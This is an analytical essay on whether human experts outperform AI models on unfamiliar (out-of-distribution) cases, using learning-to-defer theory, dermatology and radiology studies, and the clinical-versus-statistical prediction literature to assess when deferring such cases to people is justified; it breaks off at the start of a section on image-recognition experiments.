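# Do human experts handle unfamiliar cases better than AI models, and is the difference large enough to justify handing those cases to them?

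## What deferring unfamiliar cases assumes

In deferral, an AI model passes a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. Developers have built or proposed such systems for medical diagnosis, driving and the moderation of online content. One common design, novelty-triggered deferral, sends a case to the expert when some signal suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to detect such inputs, gives the example of a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene absent from its training. This design assumes that the expert will do better on unfamiliar cases than the model would have done. A fall in the model's accuracy on those cases cannot confirm this, because the expert's accuracy may fall as well.

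*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system designed to detect unfamiliar skin conditions. The researchers used 14,427 cases that medical assistants had photographed at clinics in California and Hawaii. Only 26 conditions had at least 100 cases each, enough to train a classifier, and another 199 were too rare, some with a single case. An ordinary classifier for the 26 common conditions has to assign one of them to every photograph, so a patient with one of the 199 gets a wrong diagnosis, perhaps with high confidence. The Google system therefore also computes a score for how likely it is that a case belongs to none of the 26. When the score is high enough, the system gives no diagnosis and can refer the case to a clinician. The score does not measure whether a dermatologist would then diagnose the case correctly.

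### The best possible rule

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to choose, for each case, between its own prediction and an expert's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system with a classifier, which predicts an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether to use that prediction or defer to the expert. The training data must include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones, because otherwise the system can't estimate which cases the expert is likely to get right.

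For any single input x there are two options. If the model decides, the expected error is 1 − m(x), where m(x) is the probability that the model's answer is correct. If the expert decides, the expected error is 1 − e(x), where e(x) is the expert's probability of being correct, and there is also a cost c(x) for asking. The better option is the one with the lower total, so the system should defer when

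e(x) − c(x) > m(x).

The cost is in the same units as accuracy, so a cost of 0.03 means that deferring to an expert is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three errors in every hundred deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule without a cost. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved it with a constant cost for any two fixed classifiers, the second of which can stand for an expert. They also showed that breaking the rule on one input adds a loss exactly equal to the gap between the two options, so the choice of who takes a case matters little when the model and expert are about equally good on it and a great deal when one is far better.

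An expert can outperform a well-trained model for two reasons. The first, which Mozannar and Sontag point to, is that the expert may have information the model lacks. A dermatologist can feel the lesion and ask how long it has been there, while the model has only the photograph. The second is that models make imperfect use of the information they have. If both had only the photograph, no expert could do better on average than a classifier that used it perfectly, but real classifiers fall short of that, possibly by a lot on inputs unlike their training data. A dermatologist who receives only the forwarded photograph loses the first advantage.

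The quantity e(x) also depends on which expert answers and when. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) observes that a system fitted to one doctor will misallocate cases once another doctor comes on duty. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the expert's accuracy vary over time, whereas most earlier systems treat it as fixed. As motivation, it cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

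Nobody can observe e(x) or m(x) for a single lesion, since each diagnosis is either right or wrong, so studies compare accuracy over a set of cases. The expert advantage is the expert's accuracy minus the model's on the same set. Handing over the whole set is worthwhile if this advantage exceeds the average cost of asking. But the advantage can vary within the set. If an expert is far better on half of the unfamiliar cases and worse on the other half, the expert should receive only the first half.

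### What a novelty signal measures

A novelty signal is computed from the input, the model and its training data. It uses no information about the expert, so at best it estimates m(x), which is one side of the rule.

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a system can defer optimally using only the model's chance of being right, m(x), if ranking cases by m(x) gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the model's and the expert's chances of being right. The simplest case that meets this condition is an expert with the same error rate on every input. If a dermatologist is right 85% of the time on familiar and unfamiliar cases alike, the system should defer whenever m(x) drops below 85% minus the cost of deferring. Deferring cases because they are unfamiliar tacitly relies on something close to this condition. The condition fails when the expert is a specialist who is strong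 on some inputs and weak on others, because the specialist may do even worse than the model on the cases the model is unsure about.

Novelty is a rough estimate even of m(x). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, brightening the test images in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A detector that correctly flagged the mildly brightened images as novel would have discarded about four right answers for every wrong one. The same group simulated a perfect novelty detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. When the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the model's list of answers, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in the median experiment, because the model had made those errors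 on familiar images.

Real detectors of unfamiliar inputs are far from perfect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual methods measure either how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data or how uncertain the network is about which of its labels to assign, and that neither is the same as whether the input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A standard distance-based method separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training task did not require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the network had not learned them.

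Many experiments rely on an assumption about how well experts handle the deferred cases, rather than a measurement. Roy and colleagues scored their skin system with a table of penalties, which a dermatologist had checked. A wrong diagnosis is scored 1, an unnecessary referral of a common condition 0.5, and a referral of an unseen condition 0. The zero is accurate only if the clinician's own mistakes on unseen conditions do not count. If clinicians diagnosed 40% of them correctly, the average penalty on the same scale would be 0.6. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, describe a system that sends up to 5% of medical images to a physician for review, but their experiments use the benchmark's correct labels in place of a physician. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reports a test in which the model classified images with noise added to make consultation "meaningful",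 while the simulated experts drew their answers from labels that people had given to the original images. The noise therefore lowered only the model's accuracy, although the experimenters separately weakened each expert on certain categories.

These experiments work for comparing one detection or deferral method with another. But they provide no evidence that a real expert would do better on the unfamiliar cases, because the answer is built into each experiment's design.

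### A worked example

Suppose the model is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while the expert is right on 85% of familiar cases. A small lead for the model on familiar cases is realistic in some fields. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier comparisons in dermatology as showing that neural networks frequently match or surpass dermatologists. The table gives three possibilities for the expert's accuracy on unfamiliar cases and assumes that asking the expert costs nothing.

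| Cases | Model | Expert | Expert advantage | Deferring 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 85% | −5 points | 5 more errors |
| Unfamiliar, expert falls 30 points | 60% | 55% | −5 points | 5 more errors |
| Unfamiliar, expert falls 27 points | 60% | 58% | −2 points | 2 more errors |
| Unfamiliar, expert falls 10 points | 60% | 75% | +15 points | 15 fewer errors |

The model's accuracy falls by the same 30 points in all three unfamiliar rows, so whether deferral helps depends on the expert's accuracy. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, a system without deferral is right 87% of the time overall. Sending every unfamiliar case to the expert lowers that to 86.5% if the expert scores 55% on them and raises it to 88.5% if the expert scores 75%.

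An expert's advantage may also not last. If fatigue lowered an expert's accuracy by 11 points, about as much as specificity dropped at the mammography workshop, the advantage would shrink from 15 points to 4. Deferral would then not be justified if it required an advantage of more than 5 points.

### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers usually divide unfamiliar inputs into two kinds, based on what is new about them. In covariate shift, the input looks different but the right answer stays the same. In semantic shift, the right answer is a category that was missing from training. Comparing experts with models requires a finer division into corruptions, new domains, unseen classes and rare cases.

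A corruption is a degradation of the input, such as blur, noise or occlusion, that leaves the right answer unchanged. How well an expert handles a corrupted input depends on how much information survives. A slightly grainy photograph of a mole may mislead a network trained only on clean images but give a dermatologist no trouble. With enough corruption, the information is lost and neither the expert nor the model can recover it. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one heavily brightened picture still shows a dog. When an image is that degraded, deferral helps only if the expert can take another photograph.

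A new domain is a hospital, device, country or population that supplied no training data. The boundary between a new domain and corruption is not sharp. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats a change of lighting as a minor shift and the step from photographs to sketches as a change of domain. In dermatology, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) lists different hardware and different clinical settings among the causes of wrong predictions. A model may depend on incidental features of one clinic's camera that a dermatologist would ignore. A new population can be unfamiliar to doctors too, because they also learn from the patients they see. Cino and colleagues note that physicians tend to be more accurate on the skin types they know best.

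An unseen class is a correct answer, such as a disease, that was absent from the model's training labels. A classifier with a fixed list of answers cannot name it, so m(x) is zero and any expert whose chance of success exceeds the cost of asking should get the case. This is the strongest argument for deferral, but it has limits. The expert's chance of success may also be close to zero. The detector will flag some ordinary cases by mistake, and the model may have been more accurate than the expert on those. The result also depends on the question, since a model that wasn't trained on a certain cancer cannot name it but may still correctly classify the lesion as one that needs a biopsy. And a system that writes its diagnosis in free text, as a language model does, isn't restricted to a fixed list of answers.

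A rare case is of a known kind but is uncommon or presents atypically. It need not involve any shift in the data, since a large training set also contains a few such cases. The model has had few examples, and so has the doctor, though the doctor may have studied the condition in a textbook or know a colleague who has treated it. Developers can turn rare conditions into unseen classes by leaving them off the classifier's list of diagnoses, as the Google researchers did with 199 uncommon conditions. An expert's lead on those conditions would partly reflect that choice.

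### Unfamiliar to whom

A detector measures novelty relative to one model's training data. An expert has a different history, and the two need not overlap.

An input can be new to the model but familiar to the expert. For example, a hospital might buy a new dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument dermatologists use to examine skin, that gives images a different tint. The detector may flag all of them, even though the dermatologist has used that instrument for years. Deferral looks best here, although retraining the model on images from the new device might make it unnecessary.

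Some cases are familiar to the model but unfamiliar to the doctor. Training images from many countries may include thousands of examples of a skin tone or an infection that a particular doctor rarely sees. Cino and colleagues cite work in which AI supported clinicians faced with skin types uncommon in their region. A novelty detector doesn't flag such a case, because it resembles the training images. But if the system defers for another reason, such as low confidence, it may hand the case to someone who has seen fewer similar cases than the training set contains.

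Some cases are new to both the model and the expert, such as the first patients with a disease that nobody has described. Direct evidence on such cases is scarce, but some evidence suggests that models and experts can struggle with the same images. Cino and colleagues trained networks of five designs on a public collection of skin images and picked out 190 that all the networks had misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed these and 80 images that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61 for the images the networks had got right and 0.08 for those they had got wrong.

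These images were hard, but they came from within the collection, so they were not unfamiliar in that sense. Labeling errors could explain part of the result, since a wrong label makes correct diagnoses by networks and doctors look mistaken. They would not explain why the dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images (a kappa of 0.275) than on the easy ones (0.456). The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, which accounts for some of the difficulty. A system that deferred every image on which these networks failed would have sent the doctors many cases that they could not diagnose either.

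### Three claims about unfamiliar cases

People who argue for deferral often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the model is less accurate on unfamiliar cases, that the expert's accuracy falls less, and that the expert is more accurate than the model on those cases by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of deferral. Only the third justifies deferral on grounds of accuracy. Even if it is false, law, accountability or patients' wishes may still favour a human decision.

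Testing the model on familiar and unfamiliar data is enough to show that it gets worse. Such tests are common and easy to run, but they do not measure e(x).

An expert whose accuracy falls less than the model's on unfamiliar cases is more robust, but not necessarily more accurate. The expert's advantage on unfamiliar cases equals their advantage on familiar cases plus the model's fall in accuracy minus the expert's. In the worked example, the expert starts 5 points behind, so their fall must be more than 5 points smaller than the model's for deferral to help. The model falls 30 points, so the expert must fall fewer than 25, or fewer than 22 if asking the expert carries a 3-point penalty. An expert who drops from 85% to 58% is more robust than the model but still 2 points less accurate on unfamiliar cases.

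Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, distinguished being robust to unfamiliar cases from outperforming the model on them. They hypothesised that "humans might be robust against distribution shift", and expected the gap between AI-assisted people and AI alone to narrow on unfamiliar cases even if the people did not outperform the AI. The gap did narrow, but the assisted people only occasionally did better than the AI. A narrower gap supports the claim about robustness but would not justify taking decisions away from the model. The study also tested people deciding with the model's predictions in front of them, which is a different task from deciding a deferred case alone.

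Showing that experts have an absolute advantage on unfamiliar cases requires the most demanding test, because expert and model must face the same unfamiliar cases under the conditions in which deferral would happen. Tests on familiar cases are needed only to decide whether novelty should trigger deferral. If an expert scores 95% on both familiar and unfamiliar cases and the model scores 90% on both, the expert should take all of them, provided the 5-point gain outweighs the burden of asking. A novelty signal is useful only if the expert's advantage outweighs that burden on the cases it flags but not on the rest.

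## Three views on who should decide unfamiliar cases

Some writers want human experts to decide unfamiliar cases because experts understand causes, can ask for more information and notice facts that the model doesn't include. Others deny that experts have any general advantage, and point to many studies in which simple formulas predicted at least as well as trained professionals. A third group holds that whether experts do better depends on the kind of case, so it has to be measured.

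The American psychologist Paul Meehl contributed to all three views. He invented the standard example of a person who rightly overrules a formula, reviewed the evidence that formulas usually outperform people, and told clinicians to count how often they were right when they thought a case was an exception.

### The case for leaving it to people

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Chest pain is among the most familiar complaints an emergency doctor sees, so Whyte's position covers medicine generally, not only unfamiliar cases. A narrower argument about unfamiliar cases starts from how people and models reach a diagnosis.

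Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, make this argument about radiology. They say doctors look for features that have a physiological reason to accompany a disease, while a neural network picks up whatever accompanied the disease in its training images, including accidental features. They cite a skin cancer classifier, approved in Europe as a medical device, that had learned to associate surgical skin markings with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. They also cite a pneumonia classifier that exploited differences between hospitals in how common the disease was.

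If Makino and colleagues are right, experts should do comparatively well when accidental features change and the disease stays the same, as happens in a new domain and with many corruptions. A dermatologist who knows that a purple line came from a pen will disregard it at any clinic. The argument gives less reason to favor experts on rare cases and unseen classes. Makino and colleagues write that people are more likely to fail "because of the difficulty of the task", and a disease that a doctor has never met is difficult in that sense. The evidence that doctors and networks use different features is also partial. The experiment with blurred mammograms by Makino and colleagues suggested that they do for soft tissue lesions, but was inconclusive for tiny calcium deposits.

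An expert can also gather more information. The physician Robert Wachter grants that "given a curated set of facts, AI will often outperform humans in diagnosis", as quoted by two opponents whose reply he published on his blog, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). But he objects that somebody has to curate the facts. Patients usually don't know which parts of their story matter, so a doctor has to draw them out with questions. In an unfamiliar case, the useful question may not be on any standard list, such as whether the patient keeps parrots. A doctor can ask that question, which an image classifier can't, and can also order another scan, phone a colleague or have the patient come back in a week. All of this takes time and access to the patient, which a doctor working through a queue of forwarded images may not have.

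### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known argument that people notice facts that formulas leave out comes from Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg predicts that he will stay at home.

Meehl expanded the example in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion score to calculate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema. The equation has no term for broken legs because none of the sociologist's 750 cases involved one. If the professor has broken his leg, the sociologist can still confidently predict from general knowledge of causes that he won't go. Everyone knows that injuries that keep people from moving about,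 such as a broken leg, prevent activities that require it, such as a trip to the cinema.

The example is an easy one, though, because the observer knows a fact that the equation leaves out, and that fact is certain and nearly decisive. A faint shadow on a scan, or a feeling that a patient is somehow different, is seldom so clear.

The broken-leg case also differs from novelty-triggered deferral because a person, not a detector, spots the exception. The professor's age, subject and introversion score are ordinary, so no detector that reads only those inputs would flag his case. The observer knows about the leg and overrules the equation without being asked. A deferral system sends the expert a case because its inputs look unusual, and the expert may know nothing more about it. The broken leg is therefore a better argument for letting people override a model than for handing them the cases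 a detector flags.

Even as an argument for overriding a formula, the broken-leg example depends on how often people see exceptions that are not there. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. Ten involve a real exception that makes the formula wrong, and it is right on 90% of the other 990. An expert who recognises 9 of the 10 exceptions and reverses the formula's answer corrects 9 errors. But suppose the expert also sees an exception in 50 of the ordinary cases. The formula had 45 of those right, so reversing them corrects 5 errors and creates 45. In total, the expert corrects 14 errors and adds 45, for a net loss of 31. With only 10 false alarms, the expert would correct 10 errors and add 9, for a net gain of one. When real exceptions are this rare, an expert helps only by raising false alarms on no more than about 1% of ordinary cases.

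### Clinical versus statistical prediction

Psychologists have compared people with formulas since before the Second World War. They call a prediction clinical when a person combines the information mentally, and statistical, actuarial or mechanical when a fixed rule combines it. The rule may be as simple as adding up a few test scores. About 20 such comparisons had been published when Meehl wrote his book, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians.

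By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* in 1989, there were close to 100 studies and the result had hardly changed. One of their main examples is a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 judges to decide from personality test profiles whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added the scores on three of the test's scales and subtracted those on two others was right 70% of the time.

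Mechanical prediction typically has a modest advantage over clinicians' judgment, but the advantage recurs across many tasks. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians substantially outperformed it in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in most of the rest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports a "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

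The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this literature that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to hand their cases to a formula simple enough for a bright child to calculate. They add that finding such a formula takes some expertise.

People fall short mainly in combining information. They are good at collecting it, and the numbers that go into a successful formula are often a professional's impressions. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe, pathologists coded features of patients' biopsies and also rated the overall severity of the disease. A formula that used their coded observations predicted how long the patients lived, but their overall ratings did not.

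Dawes, Faust and Meehl agreed with the broken-leg argument that a clinician might do better than a formula by spotting rare events it leaves out. But in the studies they reviewed, clinicians who saw the formula's answer and could override it found too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. In one such study, judges improved when given the result of Goldberg's rule, but still did worse than if they had always followed it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might outperform it, and noted that nobody had tested this properly.

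It is unclear how far this record applies to unfamiliar cases. Researchers mostly tested each formula on people similar to those they had built it on, so few of the cases were unfamiliar. The record shows that experts' judgement is not generally superior, and it gives reason to distrust their sense that a case is special, but it doesn't measure how experts or formulas perform once conditions have changed. Good results for simple formulas also don't show that image classifiers will handle new kinds of input well. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights has many more ways to rely on an irrelevant detail, such as a surgeon's pen mark, than a rule that adds five test scores.

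Some of the literature supports letting people decide. In a 1996 review, Grove and Meehl found that clinicians clearly outperformed formulas in 8 of 136 studies. They attributed these results to a mixture of chance and the clinicians having more data than the formula. The observer in the cinema example also had more data. But more data does not guarantee that people will do better. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the evidence included an interview with the patient.

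### What expert intuition requires

Some experts make fast, accurate judgements that they cannot explain. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of fire commanders and nurses, agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can see reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. A neonatal nurse who has watched hundreds of infants can learn to recognise the start of an infection. A stock picker gets plenty of feedback, but the cues predict very little.

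Confidence cannot replace these conditions. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them. The prompt and consistently favourable feedback misled him about his ability to predict the disease.

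An unfamiliar case tends to fail the second condition. A doctor who has seen a disease once, or never, has had no feedback on it, and a doctor who reads a scan from an unfamiliar machine has had no feedback on how that machine distorts the picture. Intuition from other cases may still transfer, for example if the new machine only changes the tint, but the doctor can't tell whether it has by how certain they feel. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and don't know which tasks are which.

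Their account leaves intact two arguments for giving unfamiliar cases to people. First, they regard the ability to see that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of genuine expertise, and a doctor who sees this can stop, search the literature and call a specialist. Second, their two conditions don't apply to deliberate reasoning. The sociologist who predicts that someone with a broken leg won't go to the cinema doesn't need long practice with similar cases. The conditions do undermine the hope that an expert's quick glance at a flagged image will usually be right.

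### Whether doctors make medical AI worse

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) update the older argument in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They disagree with the American College of Physicians, which wants AI to have only a supporting role. They contend that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five mental tasks, from questioning the patient to managing chronic disease, and that a physician who stands by to correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence and notes that their co-author Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and that another co-author, Vinod Khosla, has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

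Their main support is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but it was less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay offers two explanations. People tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Physicians may also lose skills they no longer practise, as researchers have observed in endoscopists who got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies.

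The 106 experiments are consistent with the rule for deferral, but they do not show whether humans or AI models are better on unfamiliar cases. Whichever does worse on average over a whole test set can still do better on a small group of cases within it. The people in these experiments also mostly worked alongside the AI instead of deciding alone.

The essay has more direct evidence on difficult cases. In a test of 56 such cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, although the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. However, according to Medical Economics, the essay includes the caveat that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, including on cases with atypical features, which are one of the kinds a deferral system would pass to human experts. The essay also includes the caveat that most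 of its evidence comes from simulated examinations. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, includes the same warning about its table of trials, most of which used written cases with the facts already in order.

Wachter had raised the question of who gathers the facts, citing an Oxford study in which a language model diagnosed substantially worse when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written summary. In their reply on Wachter's blog, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that one of them reported "the worst headache" of a person's life as a bad headache. They add that when actors played patients, physicians who reviewed the conversations rated Google's AMIE system favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the main complaint, and human doctors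 50%.

They also cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and could read the AI's advice, but their recommendations were still worse than the AI's. However, the visits were for common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms, and the researchers counted only those in which the AI was confident enough to recommend something. This excluded the cases that a deferral system would have passed to a doctor.

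Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary. He still disagrees with the essay about what else doctors contribute and whether patients will keep valuing it. Those other contributions are reasons to keep doctors involved, but not to expect more accurate answers on unfamiliar cases.

### The case for measuring

When a clinician says that a case is different, Meehl asks why anyone should believe it. He wrote in 1954 that the only rational way to find out is to study how often the clinician is right when he says so. This test doesn't assume in advance that either the clinician or the formula is better. If doctors are right 60% of the time when they overrule a formula, the formula would have been right in at most 40% of those cases, and the doctors should keep overruling it.

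Learning to defer turns the same idea into a procedure, and Mozannar and Sontag's rule doesn't favour people by default. They add that the comparison between expert and model depends partly on how developers train the model. In one of their examples, the data fall into two groups, an expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the model can separate categories only with a straight line. When developers train the model alone, it is fitted to both groups and classifies neither well. When they train it together with a rejector, which sends cases to the expert based on the expert's strengths, the model is fitted to the smaller group, the expert handles the larger one, and the error is as low as possible. The expert's lead on the larger group therefore depends partly on how the developers chose to train the model.

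Even researchers who work this way sometimes start from an assumption about people. Tailor and colleagues use "human" and "expert" interchangeably because, as they explain in a footnote, "we assume that all humans involved can possibly outperform the predictive model". Read strictly, this means only that each person might beat the model on some inputs, not necessarily unfamiliar ones. That is a reasonable condition for studying deferral. Their system also checks a small sample of each person's past answers before deciding whether to defer to that person. But a reader who takes the footnote to mean that a human is a safe fallback is assuming something that still needs to be tested.

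Measuring who handles unfamiliar cases better is also difficult. Mozannar and Sontag assume that a system's training examples come from the same distribution as the cases it will later face. An out-of-distribution case breaks that assumption for both the expert's record and the model's. One version of the system by Tailor and colleagues searches an expert's past answers for cases similar to the current one, but it will find little if the expert has never answered a similar case.

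Researchers can partly get around this by testing kinds of novelty. They can keep one hospital's images out of the training data, blur a set of scans, or leave a known disease off the model's list, and give the same cases to experts and the model. The result should carry over to another hospital or omitted disease if it resembles the one they tested. A known disease left out of training is an imperfect substitute for one that nobody has described yet, because doctors will have read about the known one.

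Small samples are a further obstacle. Suppose an expert is right on 75% of a type of case and the model on 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. A test on 100 such cases would estimate the expert's advantage at 15 points, give or take 13. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 660 cases, and few hospitals could find that many examples of a rare disease. Researchers can pool rare diseases to get a usable sample, but the pooled figure may not show that an expert is excellent on some of them and poor on others.

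### When forecasters adjust for special events

For decades, companies that supply goods have been running something like a test of the broken-leg argument. They use software to project sales from past figures. Their planners then change some of the projections by hand, supposedly because they know of something the past figures don't reflect, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a large customer. The actual sales figures soon show whether each change helped.

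*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), by Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, examined people's adjustments to forecasts, using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. The adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average in three of the companies, but not in the fourth, a retailer. People did better than one would expect from the work of Dawes, Faust and Meehl.

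Planners' large adjustments to the software's forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. This is probably because planners make large changes when they have definite news and small ones when they feel the number looks slightly off. Adjustments that lowered a forecast were much more likely to help than those that raised it. Planners also wrongly raised forecasts (sales came in below the software's original figure) more often than they wrongly lowered them. Fildes and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards optimism.

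The study supports both Meehl's example as he told it and the warning that people find too many exceptions. Planners did well where they probably had strong, specific information, and poorly where they were tinkering or being optimistic. A company could have kept much of the benefit by discouraging small changes and reviewing upward ones closely. It could learn this only from its records, because planners presumably thought the small changes were worthwhile when they made them.

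The comparison has two limits when applied to deferral. The planners chose which forecasts to change, as the observer in the cinema example did, whereas a deferral system selects the cases for the expert. Their software also used past sales but not the promotion calendar, so part of the human advantage would disappear if the company added the calendar to the forecast. Still, the planners' success suggests that a person who receives a flagged case is most likely to help when they know something definite that the model was never given.

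### The questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, and the answers may differ between corruptions, new domains, unseen classes and rare cases.

- Does the expert have information the model lacks at the moment of decision? Wachter's argument and the broken-leg example both need this. An expert who sees only the forwarded image has to win by using the same information better.
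- Does knowledge of causes keep experts accurate when surface features change? Makino and colleagues expect it to. But on LAION-C, a 2025 set of deliberately distorted images, the best models matched or beat the best human observers, and recognising everyday objects is something people practise all their lives.
- Can experts recognise the limits of their own skill? If they know when a case is beyond them, they can look for help. Kahneman and Klein doubt that they reliably do.
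- Who is better at spotting exceptions, the expert or the system? Clinicians who chose for themselves chose too many. A detector may choose better or worse, and the expert then has to be good at the cases it selects.
- Do AI systems that can question patients and order tests perform as well on unfamiliar real cases as on written ones? If they do, doctors lose their advantage in gathering facts, except where the facts require a physical examination.
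- Will experts stay as good as they are when machines take the ordinary cases? Emanuel and colleagues predict a loss of skill. A measurement made before deployment would then overstate what the expert can do a few years later.
- Are the cases numerous and similar enough to test? Where they are, a study can settle who should take them. Where they are not, whoever designs the system has to argue from the nearest kind of case that somebody has measured.

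## Whether people recognise distorted and unusual images better than models

Corrupted images are the easiest unfamiliar inputs to study, because a researcher can blur or scramble a photograph of a boat and still know that the right answer is "boat". Since 2017, several laboratories have tested people and neural networks on photographs degraded in the same ways. People did far better in the first comparisons. By 2025, the best models did better than the average person on every type of corruption in one demanding test, but people were still much better than most models at recognising objects from odd angles.

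### How to make the comparison fair

These experiments use psychophysics, which measures how human perception changes as a stimulus varies in controlled steps. The first difficulty is that people and networks name things differently. Most people call a German shepherd a "dog", but many image classifiers learn from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and choose among its 1,000 categories, which include over a hundred breeds of dog.

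In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair, clock and airplane. People answered by clicking on one of 16 icons. For each network, the researchers added up the probabilities it gave to the ImageNet classes within each category (for example, all the breeds of dog) and took the category with the highest total as its answer. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time for both people and networks.

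The researchers then degraded the photographs in steps, for example by lowering contrast from 100% to 1% over eight levels. Using several levels shows where accuracy starts to fall and how steeply. A single level could be too easy or too hard to reveal a difference between people and models.

Viewing time is the hardest thing to equalise between people and models. The networks in these experiments process an image in one pass, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which takes time. Geirhos and colleagues therefore showed each image for 200 milliseconds and immediately covered it with a noise pattern, which interrupts much of that feedback. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click an answer. They sat in a dark room, with a chin rest to keep them at a fixed distance from the screen. An online experiment could not have ensured these conditions.

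The time limit is fair for testing whether networks resemble the first moments of human vision, but less fair for deciding who should handle a case, since radiologists can look at a scan for much longer than a fifth of a second. Results from such brief glimpses probably understate what people can do.

### When people were far ahead

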